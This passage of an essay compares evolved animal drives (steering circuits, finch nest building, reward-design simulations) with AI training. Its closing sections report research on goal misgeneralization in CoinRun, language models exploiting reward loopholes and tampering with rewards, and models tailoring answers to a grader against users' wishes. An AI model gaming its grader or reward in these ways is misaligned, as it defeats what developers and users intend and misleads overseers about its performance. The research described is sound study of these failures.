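Miller also cited evidence that genes influence people's values. Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller reports that even political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller would expect it to fall if genes set up only a few simple rewards before birth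 and experience shaped everything else.

But we can't tell from heritability how genes produce their effects. Turner notes that mathematical ability seems to be heritable too, although our ancestors were hardly selected for it. Genes may affect how well certain brain regions learn, without specifying any mathematics. We also can't use heritability to detect a preference that everyone shares, for the same reason that comparing individual weaverbirds could not rule out a shared template.

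Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, suggests that the rise with age occurs because people with different inborn rewards need time to find the ways of life that suit them. For example, a child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing cannot adopt those ideas before hearing of them.

Miller is right that selection doesn't need to read a brain, but it can only favour mechanisms that genes can build. His evidence therefore makes finding such a mechanism more important, and Byrnes has proposed one.

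### Two subsystems and the predictors between them

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes treats Turner's difficulty as a "symbol grounding problem", the problem of connecting symbols or concepts to things in the world. He begins his answer by dividing the brain into two parts.

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Genes set its broad layout, but its fine connections start out more or less random, so it is of little use until it learns. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which control reflexes and supply rewards.

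Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. For a mouse, a dark shape that expands overhead often means a diving bird. Genes can connect an escape response to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem with inborn detectors for such shapes. The mouse's visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise them too, but genes cannot connect the response to neurons whose role is not yet set.

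Byrnes links the two subsystems with perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for flinching, crying or tasting salt.

A flinch predictor, for example, starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Whenever the animal flinches, the predictor strengthens its connections from neurons whose activity helped predict the flinch, while connections from the other neurons weaken. After enough flinches, the predictor responds to whatever the animal has learned to recognise as a sign that a flinch is coming. It then sends its prediction back to the steering subsystem.

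Genes can lay down this return connection in advance because they only have to specify where the flinch predictor is and what its output does. Learning then connects the predictor to the neurons that represent a spider, so the model avoids Turner's obstacle: genes don't have to specify which neurons those will be. The steering subsystem receives a signal that a flinch is likely, without receiving the concept of a spider. The model is a version of the critic's proposal that uses each real flinch as an example instead of a stored picture.

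Separate predictors could also explain why Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats pressed the salt lever more once they were short of sodium. A single record of how rewarding the lever had been could not explain the increase, because the rats had learned about the lever before they needed salt. A separate predictor could have learned that the lever led to a salty taste. Once the rat needed sodium, its steering subsystem would turn that prediction into a reward. Byrnes explains a similar experiment this way. The rats might instead have remembered the taste and used the memory to plan, but the memory would still need some connection to their hunger for salt.

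### A spider out of sight

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses spiders to explain why the predictors need to influence the reward itself. Seeing a big spider and knowing that one is nearby are both reasons for caution. Genes can build a detector for a visible spider, perhaps one that responds to small, dark things moving fast, but they cannot build one for a spider hidden behind the sofa, because the eye receives no signal from it.

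Suppose a spider runs towards a woman. Her inborn detector makes her flinch and produces a negative reward, and her flinch predictor learns that the idea of a spider tends to come before a flinch. Later a friend tells her there is a spider on her back. She sees nothing, but the words activate the idea of a spider, which activates the predictor. Her steering subsystem then produces some of the same unpleasant response. Marblestone gives a similar account in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Byrnes adds in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the response to a real spider is usually stronger than the anticipation.

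She could also come to dread hidden spiders without any such predictor. A reward-learning system has a value function, its own learned prediction of future reward. Hidden and visible spiders have a lot in common, so a bad encounter with a visible one would lower the predicted value of both. Byrnes calls this generalization downstream of the reward, because the reward still depends only on visible spiders.

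Downstream generalization does not last. Whenever the woman knows of a hidden spider and nothing unpleasant follows, her value function moves back towards zero. If the predicted value of a hidden spider starts at −10 and each uneventful occasion removes a fifth of the error, the prediction is about −1 after ten occasions. She could also make herself feel better about a visible spider by closing her eyes.

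In upstream generalization, learned concepts affect the reward. Suppose the woman's predictor produces a reward of −4 whenever she believes a spider is near. Her value function then moves towards −4 instead of zero. At the same learning rate, it goes from −10 to about −4.6 after ten occasions and ends up close to −4. She keeps avoiding hidden spiders because knowing about one is itself unpleasant.

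This only works if the predictor does not unlearn its response too. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can override a prediction when it has better information, and the predictor learns from the difference. Otherwise, it accepts the prediction as if it were the real signal, which leaves no error to learn from. The fear of hidden spiders will therefore last only if the steering subsystem treats an empty view as a lack of information. If it took the empty view as evidence that there was no spider, the predictor would gradually stop responding.

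Byrnes's argument also understates how well downstream generalization sometimes works. A value function predicts future reward, so if hidden spiders often come out, it will keep giving them a negative value even without help from a predictor. The case for upstream generalization is stronger when the unseen thing seldom leads to the visible one, as in Byrnes's example of sympathy. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they never see the friend suffer.

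### A finch and a new kind of string

The model can be applied to Bailey's finches, though this is a reconstruction and nobody has observed these steps in a bird's brain.

A male's steering subsystem would supply the urge to collect material and an inborn success signal, perhaps one that occurs when a piece stays where he pushes it. String is long, thin and loose, like grass, so it would trigger the urge the first time he saw it. As he built, stiff pieces would produce the success signal more often than flexible ones. A predictor for that signal would learn which sights and textures tend to come before it. The next time he saw both kinds of string, the stiff one would activate the predictor more strongly, and his steering subsystem would make it more attractive before he touched it.

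This fits the finches' change of preference after at most 100 pieces. The model would need a different predictor for Muth's green and brown hay, because the two colours handle the same way. One trained to predict the sight or sound of chicks could learn to respond to the colour of a successful nest. But the model doesn't explain why males that had built with their favourite colour still preferred it after losing their eggs.

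Downstream learning would explain the string results equally well, since a male gets real feedback from every piece he handles. Upstream generalization would matter more for material he recognises but cannot use, such as stiff string behind glass. With downstream learning alone, he should lose interest in that string as it repeatedly failed to lead to building. A reward from the predictor could keep him interested, provided his steering subsystem did not treat the lack of building as a failure.

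A predictor would also spread any mistake in its training signal. For example, the success signal might be the same for dangerous twine as for safe material. The model explains how an old drive can extend to a new object, but not whether the object will be good for the animal.

### Brain activity in building birds

Biologists know little about what happens in a finch's brain while it builds a nest. Healy's *Adding the neuro to cognition* reviews studies that looked for genes that become active in neurons shortly after they fire. Male zebra finches that picked up and carried more material had more of this gene activity in a pathway that controls sequences of movements and in the dopamine reward system. Carrying material, putting it down and tucking it into the nest was also associated with activity in parts of the cerebellum and in a network involved in social behaviour.

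Activity in the reward system is what we would expect if collecting material is rewarding in itself, but it also fits almost any theory in which birds like building, including one without predictors. It doesn't show whether reward makes a male collect more or collecting more produces the reward. The method adds up activity over a period, so it cannot separate a response to seeing a piece of string from a response to placing it, and the reconstruction depends on that difference.

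Healy also reports that bird species that build cup nests tend to have a more folded cerebellum than species that build platforms or no nest. The cerebellum controls skilled movement, among other things, so the extra folding may reflect the handling that a cup requires. Healy concludes that the neural evidence so far links nest building to movement and reward, but does not yet show much about what builders learn or remember.

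### Many kinds of cell in small regions

Evidence about the two subsystems themselves comes mostly from mice. The preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) argues that the subsystems have grown in different ways. It uses atlases that sort mouse brain neurons into types by which genes are active in them. The learning regions (cortex, striatum and cerebellum) contain huge numbers of neurons but largely repeat the same types. The steering regions (hypothalamus and brainstem) have fewer neurons and many more types. The number of types rises more slowly than the number of neurons among learning regions, but faster among steering regions.

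Marblestone explained to Patel why inherited circuits might need so many cell types. To connect without learning, two neurons have to recognise each other, most likely by the proteins they carry. A circuit for flinching at spiders therefore needs cells that differ chemically from those in a circuit for tasting salt. A region that learns can use the same cells for many purposes, because experience determines what they represent.

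This is good evidence that the steering regions contain many specialised circuits. Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of these neurons made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, so at least some of the circuits drive specific motives. However, the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, swallowing and much else, which may account for many of the cell types. The study compares regions within one species' brain, so it is only indirect evidence of how those regions grew during evolution. None of this evidence shows that trained predictors connect the two subsystems.

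The preprint is also not independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping while they wrote. But the cell atlases predate the preprint, and anyone can use them to check the pattern.

Chen and Macosko give an example of a steering circuit that has become unreliable. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, day length has become a worse guide to when the plants grow, but the caribou still follow it. A predictor that learned to anticipate the urge to migrate would only lead them to make the same mistake earlier.

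### Marblestone's case for the model

Marblestone's argument from cell types relies on the same mouse atlases as the preprint's, so the two aren't independent evidence. In Asterisk, he also cites studies that found circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus. These studies support the idea that steering regions contain social drives, but not that learned concepts can trigger them.

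His evidence from songbirds is more useful. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. As it does, its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, though these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. So the bird's reward depends on something it has learned, which is what upstream generalization requires. Zebra finches are songbirds too, so they could conceivably have a similar arrangement for nest material. But a song is one particular memory in a brain system specialised for singing, while the predictors in Byrnes's model have to work with almost any concept.

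Fruit flies provide some evidence that a brain can have many separate teaching signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. Each compartment could be training its own predictor. The comparison holds fully only if the compartments' outputs also influence later rewards in the way the model describes.

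Marblestone also argues for this design on the grounds that it needs little genetic information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or less than one gigabyte of information, and much of that is used to run ordinary cells. He and Patel discuss how little of it a list of reward rules and a plan for a learning system would take up. Predictors would let short rules cover situations that the rules don't specify. Evolution could favor the design for this reason, but brains may work differently.

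He calls the theory "very speculative" and acknowledges its gaps. Nobody has identified a complete set of the predictors or established how many there are. Their location is also uncertain. Marblestone's essay places them mainly in the striatum and nearby regions, but in the interview he suggests the amygdala or parts of the cortex. Researchers also don't know when the steering subsystem would accept a prediction and when it would override one, and the argument about hidden spiders depends on this.

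### What would test it

Marblestone wants researchers to map every connection in a mouse brain, in the human steering subsystem, and in the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He told Patel that real progress would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. His organisation works with a group that develops brain-mapping technology, so he has a stake in this. Such maps could reveal whether many separate pathways run from the learning regions to the steering circuits, as the model predicts, but not what a pathway does while an animal is learning.

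An experiment with mice could test that more directly. Researchers would let a mouse see a model predator move behind a screen, then remove the model through a hidden door so that it never reappeared. They would first need to find neurons that behaved like a predictor, responding both just before the mouse fled from a visible predator and while the mouse was near the screen. In half the mice, they would silence the connection from these neurons to the steering subsystem whenever the predator was out of sight.

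If Byrnes is right, mice with the connection intact should keep avoiding the screen for longer, because being near it would still produce a negative reward, while mice with the connection silenced should gradually lose their fear. Silencing the connection while the predator is visible should not stop a mouse from fleeing, since the inborn detector does not need the predictor. If both groups lost their fear equally fast, either the researchers had silenced the wrong neurons or the steering subsystem had treated the empty view as evidence that the predator was gone. Recording from the steering subsystem during the hidden periods would help distinguish these explanations, because in the second case the steering subsystem would receive the prediction but override it.

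## Evolved rewards in computer simulations and the comparison with AI training

Byrnes's model explains how learned concepts could influence inborn rewards, but it takes those rewards as given. Simulations offer a way to study why animals have the drives they do. Researchers can't rerun a real animal's evolution with different drives, but they can give the same simulated learner thousands of different reward functions and see which one serves it best.

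### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a definition of the best reward function. They start from fitness, a score for a whole lifetime. In nature it would depend on offspring, and in their simulations it depends on eating. The best reward function is the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness over all the worlds it might be born into. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), wrote this as a formula. In slightly simpler notation:

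`r* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼[F(h)], where W ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), W⟩`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A` | The learner, including its senses and its method of learning |
| `R` | All the reward functions the learner could use |
| `r` | One of those reward functions |
| `P` | How likely each possible world is |
| `W` | One world, picked at random according to `P` |
| `h` | Everything that happens when the learner lives in `W` with reward `r` |
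| `F(h)` | The fitness of that life |
| `𝔼` | The average over worlds and over chance events within a life |
| `arg max` | The choice of `r` that makes this average largest |
| `r*` | The best reward function |

There are two searches, one inside the other. The learner searches for behaviour that earns reward in its own world, and evolution (or a researcher) searches for the reward that makes such learners fit. Singh and colleagues expected the reward to capture what all the worlds have in common and learning to capture the rest. A finch's urge to gather material would then come from the reward, and its preference for one sort of string from learning.

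### Thirst, boxes and hidden worms

In the 2009 paper's first experiment, a simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed between lifetimes. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

They compared the best of these with the best "fitness-based" reward, which distinguishes only moments that add to fitness from all others. The best reward overall also penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness. If the thirst penalty was much above 0.04, the agents drank so often that they ate too little.

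In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes. An agent that opened a box had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than in its other situations. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, much as a young animal plays, and could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn how to use the boxes. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

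The 2010 paper added a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the bird could not see it without going there. The bird planned its moves with a model of the world that left out where it had recently been, so it kept expecting worms where it had already eaten them.

The researchers let the reward combine eating with a bonus for doing something the bird had not done recently. The bonus for an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same place, so it was 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The best combination gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147.

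| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best mixture of eating and the bonus | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded for exactly what counted as fitness therefore did far worse than a bird with no reward. The rewarded bird got stuck because its faulty model kept sending it to the wrong places. The bonus made the bird search the corridors even though its model was still wrong.

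### Why fitness is often a poor reward

Singh and colleagues conclude that good rewards partly make up for the learner's limitations. In the box experiment, life was too short to learn the best behaviour from food alone. In the worm experiment, the bird could not represent the information it needed. If an agent had enough time, a stable world and an adequate representation of that world, a fitness-based reward would eventually have led it to the fittest behaviour, though it might still have wasted much of its life learning.

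They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar result about human preferences. A person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Anyone else benefits from wanting intermediate things such as food and sex. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about early brains, and the simulations also measure how much intermediate rewards can help.

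However, the researchers made the search easier than evolution's. They chose which features a reward could depend on, and they included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected it to help.

The simulations also selected and tested each reward in the same range of worlds, so they do not show how a good reward performs outside that range. Suppose thirst stopped interfering with eating. An agent with the winning reward would still receive less reward when thirsty, so it would keep walking to the water even though the trips no longer helped it eat. The formula can't prevent this, because `P` includes only the worlds used to select the reward.

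### Red food and red plastic

A small example shows when selection would favour a reward that also works in an unusual world. Suppose that red things are food in most worlds and plastic in a few. An animal rewarded for picking up red objects learns quickly, and its fitness is 95 where red things are food but 0 where they are plastic. An animal rewarded for a full stomach learns more slowly because the feedback comes later, but its fitness is 85 in both kinds of world.

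If a share p of past worlds had red plastic, the average fitness of the first reward, which is for red, is 95(1 − p). The second reward's average is 85, so it is higher only when p is above 10/95, or about 10.5%. If 5% of worlds had red plastic, the reward for red would still have the higher average, at 90.25, but at 20% its average would fall to 76.

If no past world had red plastic, selection favors the reward for red objects every time, however disastrous it will be once plastic arrives. Selection favors robust rewards only if past conditions varied enough for fragile ones to reduce fitness. The mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt could have evolved without such variation.

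The threshold also depends on how much robustness reduces performance. If the stomach reward gave 94 instead of 85, it would be the better reward once red plastic made up just over 1% of worlds. A check that barely reduces performance can therefore evolve even if it is rarely needed.

The calculation assumes that each generation includes animals in both kinds of world. If every animal alive met red plastic in the same generation, those with the reward for red would all die without offspring, however well their ancestors had done. Rare conditions that affect a whole population at once can therefore favour robustness at a much lower p.

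Another solution is to let the reward change. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population in which learning and expectation updated the rewards. When survival began to require different behaviour, the population gave up something it had at first found rewarding. But any rule for updating rewards needs a signal that the old reward has stopped working, and that signal could be unreliable too.

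### When inherited goals and behaviour drift apart

Real animals inherit some ready-made behaviour as well as rewards. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated both in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed throughout its life, like a set of innate drives. The action network controlled the creature's movements. Learning adjusted its inherited settings to make actions that improved the evaluation more likely and those that worsened it less likely.

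Creatures did not pass on what they had learned, but learning could still affect evolution. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed that a creature whose genes are only nearly right can learn the rest, so selection can favour it before the full solution has evolved. This is often called the Baldwin effect. In Ackley and Littman's world, a creature born liking plants could learn to approach them, and its descendants might later be born approaching them.

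Once that happened, the liking for plants mattered less. A creature that approaches plants from birth might have a mutation that makes it dislike them. Learning will gradually weaken its good habit, but if the creature breeds before this does much harm, selection will hardly act against the mutation. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because well-adapted behaviour protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. They ran one successful population far beyond their original time limit, and it eventually died out. A single run can't show how often goals drift in this way.

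Learning can also override an inherited behaviour when the inherited reward doesn't cover it. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes simulated agents that could decide when to mate. When the agents learned from a reward based only on energy, they lost their tendency to mate. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for mating itself.

Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulated world and ran each type of creature 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone, and 864 for creatures that moved at random.

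This supports the original finding that the combination works best, but most of the benefit came from learning. The runs were too short to test shielding, which needs many generations. Researchers could test it by running hundreds of populations for much longer and recording whether the evaluation networks get worse while behaviour at birth stays good. They could then lengthen the creatures' lives, which should do more harm to populations with worse evaluation networks.

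Behaviour at birth therefore may not reveal what a creature's rewards will teach it later. Midler and Vazquez (2026) likewise simulated evolution as setting a network's starting connections, and found that this can speed up later learning. Reviewers for the journal eLife considered their evidence incomplete.

### Two ways to compare evolution with AI training

People who use evolution as evidence about AI often make one of two comparisons. In the first, evolution corresponds to the training process and an animal's mind to the trained system. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception, so training an AI system for one goal may produce a system that pursues another. In the second, evolution corresponds to the designers, inborn drives to the reward function they write, and learning during life to training. Singh's formula and most of the animal cases fit the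 second comparison.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI risk, thinks the first comparison is less alarming than it sounds. He accepts that old drives can have new consequences, but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AI systems will by default go catastrophically wrong. He argues that people still have their evolved drives, which have generalised in recognisable ways. People in the ancient world could not eradicate a disease, but they would have understood why someone might want to, and readers today can still follow the motives of Homer's characters. Sotala suggests that if AI systems' drives carried over to new situations this well, people would generally be happy with the result.

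Sotala also doubts that evolution ever trained humans towards one goal. Evolution can favour a trait in one period and its opposite in another, whereas developers can reward a system for the same thing from the start. His example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose training always rewarded winning.

One commenter replied that Sotala's weaker claim is worrying enough. An abstract drive such as curiosity doesn't specify any behaviour, so people or machines can suddenly act on it in completely new ways once they are able to. The commenter also suspected that AlphaGo had learned a collection of habits for different positions instead of a general desire to win.

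Sotala's evidence shows that drives can persist, but they can do so even when they no longer serve their function. Someone in ancient Greece would understand a craving for sugar, even though too much sugar is unhealthy. Ancient and modern people also share the same inborn rewards, which may be why they accept each other's motives so easily. Developers can't assume that they share these rewards with an AI system. Sotala's argument is strongest where developers want the drive for its own sake, such as a concern for people's welfare, and weaker where they reward something only because it usually accompanies what they want.

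### Pope's objection and the replies

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects both comparisons. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly grow and spread to many areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect this often point to the sudden rise of human civilisation.

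Pope attributes that rise to culture, which preserves some of what brains learn. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. In most species, almost everything the brain learned is lost at death. Once humans could pass on their knowledge, much of that learning began to accumulate. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

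AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large model, and they don't discard billions of steps of learning after one small adjustment to the training method. Pope therefore sees no hidden store of wasted learning that could suddenly produce a similar jump. He accepts that AI progress could still accelerate quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that if civilisation had grown slowly over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their descendants, we would surely be more optimistic about AI, so the opposite history must count as some evidence for pessimism. He also argues that AI systems improving other AI systems would closely resemble humans teaching other humans.

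Pope replied that an observation is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. The theory here is that powerful learning systems generally undergo sudden jumps. If culture would have caused the human jump anyway, the jump was certain whether or not the theory is true, so it is not evidence either way.

This is correct, but the strength of the evidence depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. Suppose someone thinks the jump was 80% likely without a general tendency and certain with one. The jump is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely if the tendency exists. If they gave the tendency a 50% chance beforehand, they should raise that to about 56%. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the jump is some evidence for a general tendency, though it may be very weak, as Pope says.

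The animal cases provide little evidence about sudden jumps in ability. They are more relevant to Pope's other argument, that modern humans' neglect of genetic fitness is no evidence about AI either. Pope reasons that modern people are new learners who grew up with different experiences, rather than ancient people placed in a new setting, so we should expect them to behave differently. Mowshowitz does not find this reassuring, because developers will also keep training new systems on new data with new methods.

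Pope's point does help sort the animal cases. A chick that hatches in an incubator room and follows its keeper is a new learner with an old reward, like an AI system trained from scratch on new data with an old reward function. An experienced weaverbird that refuses raffia had already done its learning when it met the material, like a trained system used in unfamiliar conditions. Evidence from one kind of case may not apply to the other.

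In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope also objects to comparing evolution with programmers, because the two select training methods for quite different reasons. This is a good reason not to use evolution to predict which reward functions developers will write. The objection is weaker when the comparison is used to predict what happens when a learner with an imperfect reward meets new conditions, because the outcome then depends on the reward, the learner and the conditions, regardless of who chose the reward.

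### What developers can do that evolution could not

Developers get far more trials, and more information from each. In Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, Ackley says he looked for the least informative teacher possible and found that it was death. Natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, which doesn't show which of its decisions were mistakes. Developers can correct a system after a single action, and what it learns stays in the network for the next round of training. Kelly reports that when Ackley and Littman let simulated creatures pass on improvements made during their lives, the best solutions to complicated problems were almost twice as good as under ordinary inheritance.

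Developers can also choose which worlds to include in training. In the red plastic example, they can put the plastic in a fifth of the training environments instead of waiting for it to appear in 10.5% of past worlds. But more varied training may also encourage a system to seek reward itself. And developers can only include problems they have thought of or can generate automatically, so they may miss the next one.

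Developers also have the advantage of access to a network's internals. Genes have to specify where a drive connects to the brain before the brain has learned anything, which is the difficulty Turner described. Developers can stop training, look for the part of a network that represents trees, and connect a reward to it. After more training, they can check whether the network still represents trees in the same way. Finding the right representation is still difficult, though, and a network may rely on several.

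Animals and AI systems also differ in when their rewards can be corrected and how many actions they try. Pope's figure of 1.2 billion updates shows that brains learn a great deal between one genetic change and the next, and evolution cannot correct a bad reward during that time. Developers can correct one at any time. But an animal tries relatively few actions. A finch may handle several hundred pieces of string while building a nest, whereas developers can let an AI system attempt a task millions of times and reinforce whatever scores best. The system could then find a flaw in the reward that no finch would find, and exploiting it could become the system's main strategy before anyone notices.

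## Trained AI agents placed in changed surroundings

An AI system that makes millions of attempts may find a flaw in its reward, but it can also learn to pursue the wrong thing when the reward has no flaw. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

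### What the agent learned

The reward function in CoinRun gives 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In this type of agent, one network chooses the actions. The value function, a separate learned prediction of future reward, helps train that network by showing whether an action turned out better than expected.

Running past the coin is an example of goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It would be reward hacking if a bug in the game also gave 10 points for jumping against a certain block, and the agent spent its time doing that, earning a high reward without collecting any coins.

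The value function had also learned the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues found that its predictions did not clearly differ between screens with and without a coin, and were highest at the end of the level. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could run through. The predicted reward peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Its actions fitted the goal "go right", while its value function fitted "get to the wall", so the value function would have been a misleading guide to what the agent would do.

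### Moving a few coins

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents did much better at finding coins in the test, and raising that share helped further. Going for the coin takes an agent almost no extra effort in the ordinary levels, since it has to reach the right-hand end anyway. Rare exceptions can therefore be enough for training to favour it, as with the low-effort check in the red plastic example.

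The game generates a new layout for each level, so the training levels already varied, but only moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, all with the coin on the right. The agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a program that randomly cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, because a coin often lies in the path of anything heading right. The agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

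The training coins don't have to cover every possible position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agents continued to rely on location until the area was quite large. It isn't clear why the maze required so much more variety than CoinRun.

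Colour can mislead an agent, as position can. In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had given them no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered. The young weaverbirds that picked up green toothpicks also followed a colour that usually came with a useful shape and texture.

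Agents can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had worked well in training, when keys were scarce. It was probably also easier to learn than opening chests, because an agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest.

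### Wrong reward or wrong pursuit?

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward. Researchers can tell them apart by scoring the agent's behaviour in the new conditions with the original reward function. An agent with a badly specified reward still scores highly while behaving in an unintended way, as the one that jumps against the faulty block does. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly, like the one that runs past the coin and gets no reward.

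More training affects the two failures differently. If the reward is right, training in the new conditions should correct the agent, as it did when the researchers moved some of the coins. But if the reward is wrong, more training will make the agent better at earning it in unintended ways. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games for language models that each contained a loophole, such as a score that only approximated the real aim or an opportunity to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

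Biologists can't read an animal's reward function, so they can't apply the scoring test directly. But in some of the animal cases, the inner signal or its cause is clear enough to suggest which failure the case more closely resembles.

| Animal case | What went wrong | Closest AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mice drinking MDG | The gut's glucose sensor responds to a molecule that provides no energy | Wrong reward |
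| Birds nesting with twine that can strangle chicks | Building with twine may feel just as rewarding as building with safe material | Wrong reward |
| Mice avoiding a grape drink after a lithium injection | The mice really were ill, but the drink was not the cause | Wrongly learned pursuit |
| Finches that bred in a warm room and added no insulation in a cold one | The way of building that had produced chicks no longer suited the temperature | Wrongly learned pursuit |

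The second row is the least certain, because nobody has identified what a bird finds rewarding about building. A chick that imprints on its keeper shows both failures. Its inborn bias towards heads also draws it to people, and it then learns to follow that particular person.

Mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt could fit either description, depending on what counts as the reward. If it is fitness, a mayfly resembles the agent in CoinRun, because eggs on a road earn none. If it is the attraction to polarised light, the reward itself is wrong, because asphalt reflects plenty of polarised light. Anyone who uses mayflies as evidence about AI needs to say which comparison they mean, since the remedy for one failure may not work for the other.

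### Models that look for the grader

Unlike the agent in CoinRun, a language model learns from text about how companies train AI systems, so it may learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

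Reward-seeking is usually hard to see because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader's criteria differed from the developers' intentions. Just saying so in the prompt might not have worked, because a model might not believe it or might recognise a test.

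Instead, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated how much more often they used a style when the grader preferred it:

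`grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)`

Here `f` is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks. A gap of 100 percentage points would mean the model always followed the grader, and a negative gap would mean it leaned towards users. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European law.

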